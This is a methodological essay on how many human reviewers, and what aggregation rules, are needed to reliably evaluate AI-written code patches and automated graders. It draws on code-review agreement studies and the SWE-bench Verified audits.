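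*Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio, 2021) compared OpenStack patches before and after review, using 27,736 patch revisions. Patches were more like previously accepted ones after review than when first submitted, especially in Python. Accepted patches also conformed more than abandoned ones, especially in JavaScript.

Neither result proves that maintainers reject code for being unfamiliar. A patch that adds a new kind of feature may need unusual code and also be riskier to merge. Contributors who know the project well may write code that is more familiar and more correct.

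These models also describe a project rather than a person. An evaluator could train one model on the patches Ana approved and another on the patches Ben approved, then check whether each model predicts its own maintainer's later verdicts better than the other model does. But if Ana mostly reviews networking code and Ben mostly reviews storage code, the models may learn the difference between networking and storage. To rule this out, Ana and Ben would need to review the same patches.

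Developers who share experience of a codebase seem to agree more. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), developers who had all contributed regularly to one codebase had an agreement of 0.78 on whether code was readable and 0.53 on whether it used familiar patterns. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers of mixed experience had an alpha of only 0.14 for readability. The two studies used different measures, and prevalence probably lowered the alpha, since the majority called 93 of 109 snippets readable. The contrast suggests an effect but doesn't measure its size.

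### Predicting one person's judgments

People differ when they choose between two pieces of working code. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. Both snippets in a pair solved the same problem but differed in comments, modularity, computational complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one snippet to strongly preferring the other.

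Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 points for pairs that differed in the amount of commenting. Two people picking answers at random, with all six equally likely, would differ by 1.94 points on average. The comparison is rough because the experts' answers were not spread evenly over the scale, but one expert's opinion about comments seems to have been nearly useless for predicting another's.

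The experts did not rate the pairs a second time, so we can't tell directly how much of this was noise. But each expert rated roughly 89 or 176 pairs, so we could check whether an expert who preferred more comments in half of their pairs also preferred them in the other half.

*Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether a model can predict one person's ratings. It used two older datasets of Java snippets scored for readability, mostly by computer science students. Nine people had rated all 200 snippets in one dataset, and 120 people had rated all 100 in the other. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, three of a person's ratings and asked it to label other snippets as readable, neutral or unreadable for that person. They compared its predictions with those of a general model trained on other people's ratings.

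The table gives average F1 scores, which combine how many of a predictor's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds. A perfect predictor scores 1.

| Predictor | Snippets tested | Nine raters | 120 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | all | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, no personal ratings | all | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| General model | all except those used as examples | 0.39 | 0.37 |
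| GPT-4o, three personal ratings | all except those used as examples | 0.38 | 0.34–0.35 |

Vitale and colleagues conclude that personalised models are less effective than the general one. That is true of the two models they compared, but the general model had learned from many ratings, while the personalised one, GPT-4o, saw only three. In the smaller group, GPT-4o did slightly better with the personal ratings than without them. In the larger group it improved more, but the general model also improved because the test snippets had changed. To find out whether personal ratings help, the researchers would have needed a control in which GPT-4o saw three ratings from someone else.

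They also looked for contradictions in 384 pairs of ratings from each dataset, each pair given by one person. They judged 32% of the pairs inconsistent in the larger group and 23% in the smaller one, because they could find nothing in the code to explain the two ratings. This is weaker evidence of noise than a repeat test, because the two snippets were different. A rater with an unusual but steady preference could look inconsistent to researchers who did not recognise it.

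In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) turned 13 developers' past sessions with coding agents into written profiles of their preferences. They then gave the profiles to an agent for tasks from other sessions, and a language model scored the results out of 100.

| Profile given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.27 |
| The developer's own | 67.64 |
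| Another developer's, chosen at random | 67.75 |
| One pooled from all developers | 68.38 |

Across five random splits of the data, a developer's own profile did no better than a stranger's, trailing by 0.1 points. It led by 8.9 points on tasks for which the developer had at least six related past sessions, but that result comes from 12 tasks in one split. That split also seems to have favored developers' own profiles by chance, since they led by about 3 points over all its tasks. The profiles of developers with many related sessions may also contain useful knowledge of the project rather than taste.

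The profiles described the developers fairly well. Two doctoral students checked 91 claims from the profiles, and each found at least weak support for about 87% of them. But the scores measured how fully the agent completed a task, not whether the developer would have accepted the code, so even a profile that captured someone's taste perfectly might not raise the scores.

Some tools already learn from review comments. *Workstream* (2026) sorts each reviewer's past comments into nine categories, such as security and testing, and uses the reviewer's focus areas and common phrases to guide an AI reviewer. Such a profile captures what Ben tends to talk about, but he may comment on tests in every review and rarely reject a patch over them.

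*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at GA technologies, a Japanese company, that turns past review comments into rules. The system first checks whether a language model would have made the same comment without help. In 627 of 974 tests (64%), the model did not make the comment in up to three attempts. Many of these comments probably depended on knowledge or preferences that the model lacked, although it may also have missed some defects.

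Of 464 rules that had a chance to apply later, 259 prompted at least one comment from the AI reviewer, and 94 led to at least one recorded code change. These figures show how much use the rules got, not how accurately they predict a reviewer. The rules also belong to a repository, so they mix one person's taste with the team's norms. No study seems to have reported how well one maintainer's past verdicts predict that maintainer's merge decisions on unseen patches.

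### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would need several maintainers from each of several projects, for example three from each of five projects in the same programming language, with 100 patches per project. A project's three maintainers and three maintainers from the other projects would each judge its patches twice. Everyone would say whether the project should merge the patch as it stands, without seeing the patch author's name or anyone else's verdict.

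The agreement rates below are invented, and everyone accepts about half of the patches.

| Invented result | One maintainer, twice | Two maintainers of the project | A maintainer and an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| Mostly personal standards | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Mostly project norms | 92% | 90% | 73% |
| A mixture | 88% | 78% | 70% |

An evaluator who measures only agreement between maintainers and outsiders can't tell the first three results apart. In the mixture, a maintainer and an outsider disagree on 30% of patches. Of those 30 percentage points, 12 come from noise, 10 from personal standards, and 8 from belonging to different projects. This breakdown assumes that outsiders are as consistent as maintainers. The 8 points would also include disagreement caused by outsiders' unfamiliarity with the code, which the evaluator could reduce by giving them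 the project's written guidelines and time to explore the code.

The direction of the disagreements helps separate taste from strictness. Suppose the 10 points come from 10 patches on which Ana and Ben consistently disagree. Ana would accept seven of them, and Ben would accept the other three. Ben's greater strictness could explain the seven but not the three, so at least three reflect a difference in taste.

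Some disagreements will look consistent by chance. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide another 24 patches by coin toss, which would account for the 12 points of noise. On about three of those patches, one of them will accept both times and the other will reject both times. The experiment would therefore need more patches to measure one maintainer's taste than to show that maintainers in general have any.

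A maintainer who never recognises a certain defect will also look steady. To prevent this, the evaluator could give every maintainer the same list of confirmed defects with each patch, so that they differ only in how much each defect matters to them. This would make the reviews less like ordinary ones, which is acceptable because the experiment is meant to measure maintainers' standards rather than their ability to find defects.

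Memory is harder to deal with. Scott and Ghinea changed variable names to disguise the programs, but a maintainer may care about those names. It would be safer to leave the code unchanged, wait longer, mix in other patches and ask at the end which ones the maintainer recognised. But if the wait is too long, the project's standards may change.

The evaluator could also test prediction by building a predictor from each maintainer's verdicts on 70 of a project's patches and trying it on the other 30. If Ben's predictor matches his verdicts on those 30 better than Ana's predictor does, after adjusting for strictness, his taste carries over to new code. If it doesn't, but he is still consistent on repeated patches, his preferences may be real but too specific to learn from 70 examples.

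The experiment would take 6,000 reviews, or 400 from each of the 15 maintainers. At half an hour per review, that is 3,000 hours, about half the time maintainers spent on the first version of FrontierCode.

### Whether writing taste down changes it

An evaluator could ask maintainers to write down their preferences, as FrontierCode does, instead of collecting hundreds of verdicts. But what they write may not match how they actually decide. Ben may have disliked certain helper functions without ever having a rule about them. Once he has written "adds no helper function", he may start rejecting patches he would previously have accepted.

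Asada and colleagues found large differences between reviewers' comments and the rules a language model made from them. Of the 56 clauses they examined in 12 rules, only two were explicit in the original discussion, 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written, and 16 had no matching passage.

In one case, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of items in a list of IDs. The resulting rule included this advice and added that, without a limit, the number of queries, loops and external calls could grow with the list. Two months later, the AI reviewer used the rule to object to an error notification inside a loop. The system's records list the comment as fixed, which can mean either that the developer changed the code or that the tool repaired it automatically. But the objection had little to do with the original suggestion, and the original reviewer might not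 have cared about the notification.

Rules can also omit the exceptions that people make. One of the AI reviewer's rules was to object to repeated logic. On a later patch, the reviewer judged that the rule applied but asked for no change because the developers had already recorded the duplication as something to fix. A maintainer may make many such exceptions without thinking to write them down.

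A language model wrote these rules, so they show what can go wrong but not how often maintainers misdescribe their own taste. Maintainers know what they meant but could still generalise too far. Mäntylä's students rarely mentioned methods with too many parameters until someone asked about them, so asking maintainers for a list of criteria may create some of the criteria.

An extension of the experiment could test whether writing a rubric changes a maintainer's judgments. After the first round of reviews, half of the maintainers would write rubrics for their projects. All the maintainers would then judge the same patches again without using a rubric. If those who wrote no rubric matched their earlier verdicts 88% of the time and the rubric writers only 80%, writing would have changed some of the writers' judgments.

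The new judgments could be better, because writing a rubric may make Ben notice that he has been inconsistent about helper functions. An evaluator who wants Ben's considered standard should use the rubric. But to predict what Ben will merge on an ordinary day, the evaluator should check the rubric against verdicts he gave before writing it. The evaluator could also keep Ben's original comments. On ten made-up code changes that contained a problem, an AI reviewer caught eight with the original discussion and all ten with the extracted rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

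## How many reviewers an evaluation needs

Separating taste from noise would take thousands of reviews, but most evaluations have simpler aims. An evaluator needs several reviewers to judge whether a particular patch is good, but one reviewer per patch can be enough to find out which of two AI systems writes better patches. Estimating what share of a system's patches maintainers in general would accept requires many maintainers, even if each reads only a few patches.

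An evaluation of what Ben would accept needs only one reviewer, Ben. Other reviewers can point out defects he missed, but only repeated reviews by Ben reduce the noise in his verdicts.

### A dependable score for each patch

Suppose several reviewers score each patch and the evaluator uses the average. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from differences between patches rather than from who reviewed them. If one reviewer's scores have reliability *r*, the remaining share, 1 − *r*, comes from the reviewer. Averaging over *k* independent reviewers leaves the differences between patches intact and divides the reviewers' share by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

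*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Solving it for the number of reviewers gives

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)).

To reach a reliability of 0.8, an evaluator needs six reviewers per patch if *r* is 0.4, but only two if *r* is 0.7. Reaching 0.9 takes 14 reviewers if *r* is 0.4.

Krippendorff's alpha is a reasonable estimate of *r*, so we can apply the formula to agreement that researchers have already measured.

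| Study | What people judged | Alpha | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Whether a patch is equivalent to the reference fix | 0.73 | 2 |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether a patch is valid, using a shared rubric | 0.60 | 3 |
| Oliva and colleagues | Whether a task's tests are adequate | 0.41 | 6 |
| Oliva and colleagues | Whether an issue is clear | 0.24 | 13 |
| *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models* | Whether code is readable | 0.14 | 25 |

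Like kappa, these numbers depend on the mix of items. If nearly all the patches are good, telling them apart takes more reviewers.

### A yes-or-no label

Evaluations usually decide a label such as "correct" or "incorrect" by majority vote. If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time. With five reviewers, it is right 94% of the time.

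This calculation assumes that each patch has a right answer, that the reviewers err independently, and that they are equally likely to be right about every patch. To see why the last assumption matters, suppose reviewers are right 95% of the time on three quarters of the patches and 35% of the time on the rest, which contain a defect that is hard to see. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only about 81% of the time. Adding more reviewers eventually lowers the figure to 75%, because a large majority is almost always wrong about the hard patches.

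*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such shared errors in a different field. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI platform, choosing from 72 labels. The people agreed with each other much more than with the models. But when another expert compared pairs of human and AI labels without knowing their source, the expert preferred the human ones 51.5% of the time, no better than chance. For several labels, the expert sided with a model against the human consensus. This was only one expert, who may have been wrong, but the result is a reason not to treat a unanimous vote as proof.

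### An average over many patches

Evaluators often care more about a system's average, such as the share of its patches that maintainers would merge, than about individual patches. Reviewing more patches makes the estimate of this average more precise, but only up to a point.

Suppose maintainers' acceptance rates for the same patches vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because some are stricter than others. If an evaluator picks four maintainers at random, their average acceptance rate will estimate the average for all maintainers with a standard error of 10 / √4 = 5 points. Having those four review more patches would measure their own acceptance rates more precisely but would not reduce this error.

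The table adds the error from sampling patches, assuming that maintainers accept about half of them and that each patch has one reviewer.

| Patches in total | Standard error, 4 maintainers | Standard error, 16 maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

With four maintainers, increasing the number of patches from 1,000 to 10,000 barely reduces the error. Increasing the number of maintainers to 16 while keeping 1,000 patches nearly halves the error and requires no extra reviews.

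Nobody seems to have measured how much maintainers' acceptance rates vary, so the 10 points are an assumption. An evaluator who has to estimate the variation from only four people should also use a wider interval. With a standard error of 5 points, the 95% interval widens from about 10 points either way to about 16, because four people give a poor estimate of the variation.

METR computed its confidence intervals by resampling patches, not reviewers, so they apply to its four maintainers rather than to maintainers in general. Whether this is a flaw depends on which maintainers the evaluation is meant to represent. If a project has only two maintainers and both take part, their average is the project's average.

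### Comparing two systems

As with FrontierCode's shared rubrics, reviewer strictness affects the comparison much less when the same maintainers review both systems' patches, because it lowers both scores by about the same amount. Giving both systems the same tasks likewise removes most of the effect of task difficulty.

The difference between the two systems' scores still varies between maintainers, for example because Ben dislikes helper functions and only one system writes many of them. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across maintainers. Four shared maintainers then leave a standard error of 1.5 points, however many patches they review. If four maintainers reviewed one system and four others reviewed the second, the standard error would be about 7 points. Separate panels would need about 89 maintainers each to match the precision of the four shared ones.

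AI judges show the same pattern. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that review code, and used three language models to judge whether each review comment was useful. The table gives the results for a reviewer based on GPT-5-mini, before and after it was set up to critique and revise its own reviews.

| Judge | Useful comments, single attempt | Useful comments, with self-revision | Difference |
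|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | +2.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% | 78.5% | +3.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.6% | 41.7% | +5.1 points |

The judges differ by nearly 60 points on how many comments are useful, but all of them score self-revision 2 to 5 points higher. If an evaluator had used GPT-5.4 for one version and DeepSeek for the other, either version could have come out ahead, depending on which judge scored which.

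### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can afford 600 reviews. They could cover 600 patches once each or 200 patches three times each. With *N* patches and *K* reviews per patch, and leaving aside lasting differences in strictness, the squared standard error of the average is

(*K* × variance between patches + variance between reviews of one patch) / *NK*.

If the budget fixes the total number of reviews, *NK*, the standard error is smallest when each patch gets one review (*K* = 1). A second review of the same patch partly repeats the first, so reviewing a new patch adds more information. If maintainers accept half the patches and single-reviewer reliability is 0.5, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points for 600 patches with one review each and 2.9 points for 200 patches with three each.

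*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that having people rate *n* documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than having them rate half as many twice.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*. They simulated ratings based on real datasets, including social media posts rated by people for offensiveness or toxicity. They then checked how much data it took to distinguish a simulated model that reproduced the human ratings from one that was slightly worse. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were not enough. On a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than fewer ratings of more items.

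The studies disagree largely because they use the ratings differently. When people rate a system's output directly, errors on different items tend to cancel out in the average. Homan and colleagues instead compared each model's responses with the human responses to the same item. If the human answer is poorly known, an evaluator can't easily tell which model came closer. An evaluator who asks maintainers to accept or reject patches is therefore better off with more patches, while one building a set of labels for testing automated graders may need more reviewers per patch.

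*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best split between items and ratings per item also depends on the measure and the data. When the task was to detect a model with 30% of its responses altered at random, one rating per item worked best for accuracy on toxic comments. For the same task, 100 ratings per item worked best for a measure based on the whole distribution of answers about the safety of conversations.

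Pandita and colleagues also show that an analysis can underestimate how many ratings are needed if it ignores that one person rates many items. In the toxicity dataset, the same people rated each batch of 20 comments. The simulation needed 2,500 ratings to detect the worse model by its accuracy when it kept these batches together, but only 500 when it treated each comment's raters as unrelated to the others. Maintainers who each review dozens of patches create the same problem, so an evaluator should record who gave each verdict and resample whole reviewers as well as patches.

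### The limit on validating an automated grader

Human reviews are often a way to check an automated grader that will then judge many more patches. Errors in the human labels limit how good that grader can appear. The expected correlation between a grader's scores and the labels is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels) × √(reliability of the grader).

A perfect grader has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1. If a single reviewer's labels have a reliability of 0.5, the grader's observed correlation with them is √0.5, or about 0.71. Four reviewers per patch would raise the labels' reliability to 0.8 and the observed correlation to about 0.89.

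The same problem affects accuracy. If the labels are right 80% of the time, a perfect grader will match 80% of them. A grader that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the reviewers', will match 74%. The noisy labels lower both scores and shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 6.

A grader can exceed this ceiling by making the same mistakes as the reviewers, so a result above it is a reason to look for shared errors.

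### The Alternative Annotator Test

Pereira and colleagues examined whether a language model could replace their human experts. Two software engineers and a technical director labelled 60 review comments from one AI reviewer as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion, or being noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 71.7% of the comments, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on only 48% to 75%.

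To avoid treating the majority label as the truth, Pereira and colleagues used a method from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test asks whether the model agrees with the group about as well as a member of the group does:

1. Leave out one person, say Ana, and keep the labels from Ben and Cleo.
2. For each comment, check whether the model or Ana agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
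3. Calculate the share of comments on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's share, because human labels cost more. The model beats Ana if its share is significantly higher than what is left.
5. Repeat this with Ben and Cleo left out in turn, and correct for running several tests.
6. Accept the model as a replacement if it beats at least half of the people.

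Suppose the model does at least as well as Ana on 72% of comments, and she does at least as well as the model on 80%. With ε at 0.2, the model has to beat 60%. Its 72% is higher, but with 60 comments the difference could easily be due to chance, so the model would fail. With 150 comments and similar results for Ben and Cleo, it would pass.

Pereira and colleagues found that Claude beat none of the three experts when the allowance ε was 0.2 or less, two at 0.3, and all three at 0.5. They concluded that Claude was a justified substitute for an individual expert once ε reached 0.3. However, it failed at 0.2, the value Calderon and colleagues used for experts. An allowance of 0.5 is so generous that a model doing at least as well as an expert on 50% of comments could replace that expert, even if the expert did at least as well as the model on 95%.

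The failure at 0.2 may reflect the small number of comments rather than a poor judge. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items, so 60 comments is near the low end. Pereira and colleagues argue that 60 was enough because the results levelled off after about 50. But they drew their smaller samples from the same 60 comments, so any sample of 50 contained most of the full set and was likely to give a similar result.

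Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories like these, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score even on this test. Passing is therefore evidence that a model represents the group's consensus, but it doesn't show that the consensus is right, or that the model would predict Ben's verdict when he disagrees with his colleagues.

This test is hard to apply in practice because maintainers rarely all review the same patches. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that needs only several labels for each item, whoever provides them. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and measures how much alpha changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, the panels that include the model must stay above 0.56.

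About 100 items were often enough for this version of the test. Even with the best prompt for each, models passed it in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, so evaluators can't assume that a capable model will pass. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level people share little judgment for the model to preserve.

### Majority vote, most severe label or full distribution

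When reviewers disagree, the evaluator has to choose how to combine their verdicts. A majority vote limits the influence of any one reviewer's mistake. The most-severe-label rule rejects a patch if any reviewer rejects it.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable patches and correctly rejects 60% of unacceptable ones, independently of the others.

| Rule | Acceptable patches rejected | Unacceptable patches rejected |
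|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 60% |
| Majority of three | 3% | 65% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 94% |

Majority voting barely improves the detection of bad patches here, because two people have to notice the problem. The most-severe-label rule catches nearly all of them, because a problem that only one reviewer notices still counts, but it rejects over a quarter of the acceptable patches. The rule also becomes stricter as the panel grows and would reject 61% of acceptable patches with nine reviewers, so scores from panels of different sizes aren't comparable.

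Using the most severe label any reviewer gives makes sense when the main risk is that reviewers overlook something and a specialist can check each objection. It makes little sense for questions of taste, because the strictest reviewer would decide every case. Weighting reviewers by their estimated reliability can improve on a majority vote for factual questions, but it gives less weight to reviewers with unusual preferences.

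Evaluators can also keep the full distribution of verdicts, for example by recording that two of three maintainers accepted a patch. This distinguishes a patch that everyone finds acceptable from one that divides people. But three reviewers give only a rough picture of the distribution. If half of all maintainers would accept a patch, three reviewers will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Pandita and colleagues cite earlier work in which capturing the distribution took more than ten ratings per item.

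Storing every verdict with the reviewer's identity costs almost nothing and lets other researchers apply any of these rules later.

### How three annotators screened SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used the most-severe-label rule to create SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind METR's study. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the developers who screened the tasks had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They then rated the severity of problems with each task's description and tests from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three raters gave the description or the tests a 2 or higher, or reported another major problem.

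This rule removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks. The developers flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI acknowledged that it was probably discarding many sound tasks, but accepted this in order to be more confident in the rest.

A majority vote could have flagged far fewer tasks. If the three developers' ratings of the tests had been statistically independent, each developer would have flagged about 27% of tasks, and a majority would have flagged 18%. If they had always agreed, a majority would have flagged 61%, the same as the actual result. The majority figure is probably in between, because their agreement about the tests was modest but better than chance.

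Even this strict rule let many flawed tasks through. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading AI systems had solved, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark even if all the tasks outside the audit were sound.

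Under the original rule, three developers had reviewed each of those 82 tasks, and none had reported a serious problem. One task had tests for three separate bugs, although its description mentioned only one. The audit had at least twice as many reviewers per task, and another team checked their objections. But the audit focused on tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so the engineers also knew where to look. We therefore can't attribute the difference to the number of reviewers alone. Some of it may also come from a stricter definition of a serious flaw.

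Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", while still citing the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter chose 286 of the 731 tasks for closer inspection, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers formed their own judgments before seeing the AI system's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They marked 249 tasks as broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200. Showing reviewers the AI analysis only after they have judged a task is worth copying, because it gives them extra evidence while preserving their independent first opinions.

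### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two AI systems, estimate how often maintainers would merge their patches, and find out how reliable the maintainers' verdicts are. The evaluator recruits 16 maintainers, two from each of eight projects, and chooses 25 tasks per project. Each system writes one patch per task, which makes 400 patches.

The same maintainer reviews both systems' patches for a task, in random order and without knowing who wrote them. Both maintainers independently review both patches for five tasks per project. Each maintainer also reviews five patches with a planted defect, and repeats the review of five other patches several weeks later.

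| Reviews | Number | Hours, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 320 patches with one reviewer | 320 | 160 |
| 80 patches with two reviewers | 160 | 80 |
| Repeat reviews | 80 | 40 |
| Patches with planted defects | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 640 | 320 |

This is 20 hours per maintainer if each review takes half an hour. The half hour is a guess, because METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took but didn't publish an average.

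If maintainers' acceptance rates vary by 10 points and they accept about half the patches, each system's merge rate will have a standard error of about 4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8 points either way. If all the variation comes from differences between projects, the interval widens to about 10 points either way, because there are only eight projects.

Suppose two systems' patches for the same task receive different verdicts 30% of the time, and the gap between the systems varies between maintainers by 3 points. The standard error of the difference is then about 4 points. The evaluation could detect a gap of 10 points but could not reliably detect a gap of 3.

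The 80 shared patches give a rough measure of inter-rater agreement. If maintainers agree on 75% of them and accept half, kappa is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. The repeat reviews help show how much of the disagreement is noise, and the planted defects show how often maintainers accept bad patches.

Validating an automated grader would require more reviews of each patch. If single-reviewer reliability is 0.5, having four people review each of 100 patches would take 200 hours and give labels with a reliability of 0.8. The evaluator would also need projects with four maintainers willing to review.

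Detecting a 3-point gap between the systems would take much more reviewing. With the same 16 maintainers, it would require about 1,800 tasks, and reviewing both systems' patches once would take about 1,800 hours. Even then, a true 3-point gap would reach statistical significance only about half the time.
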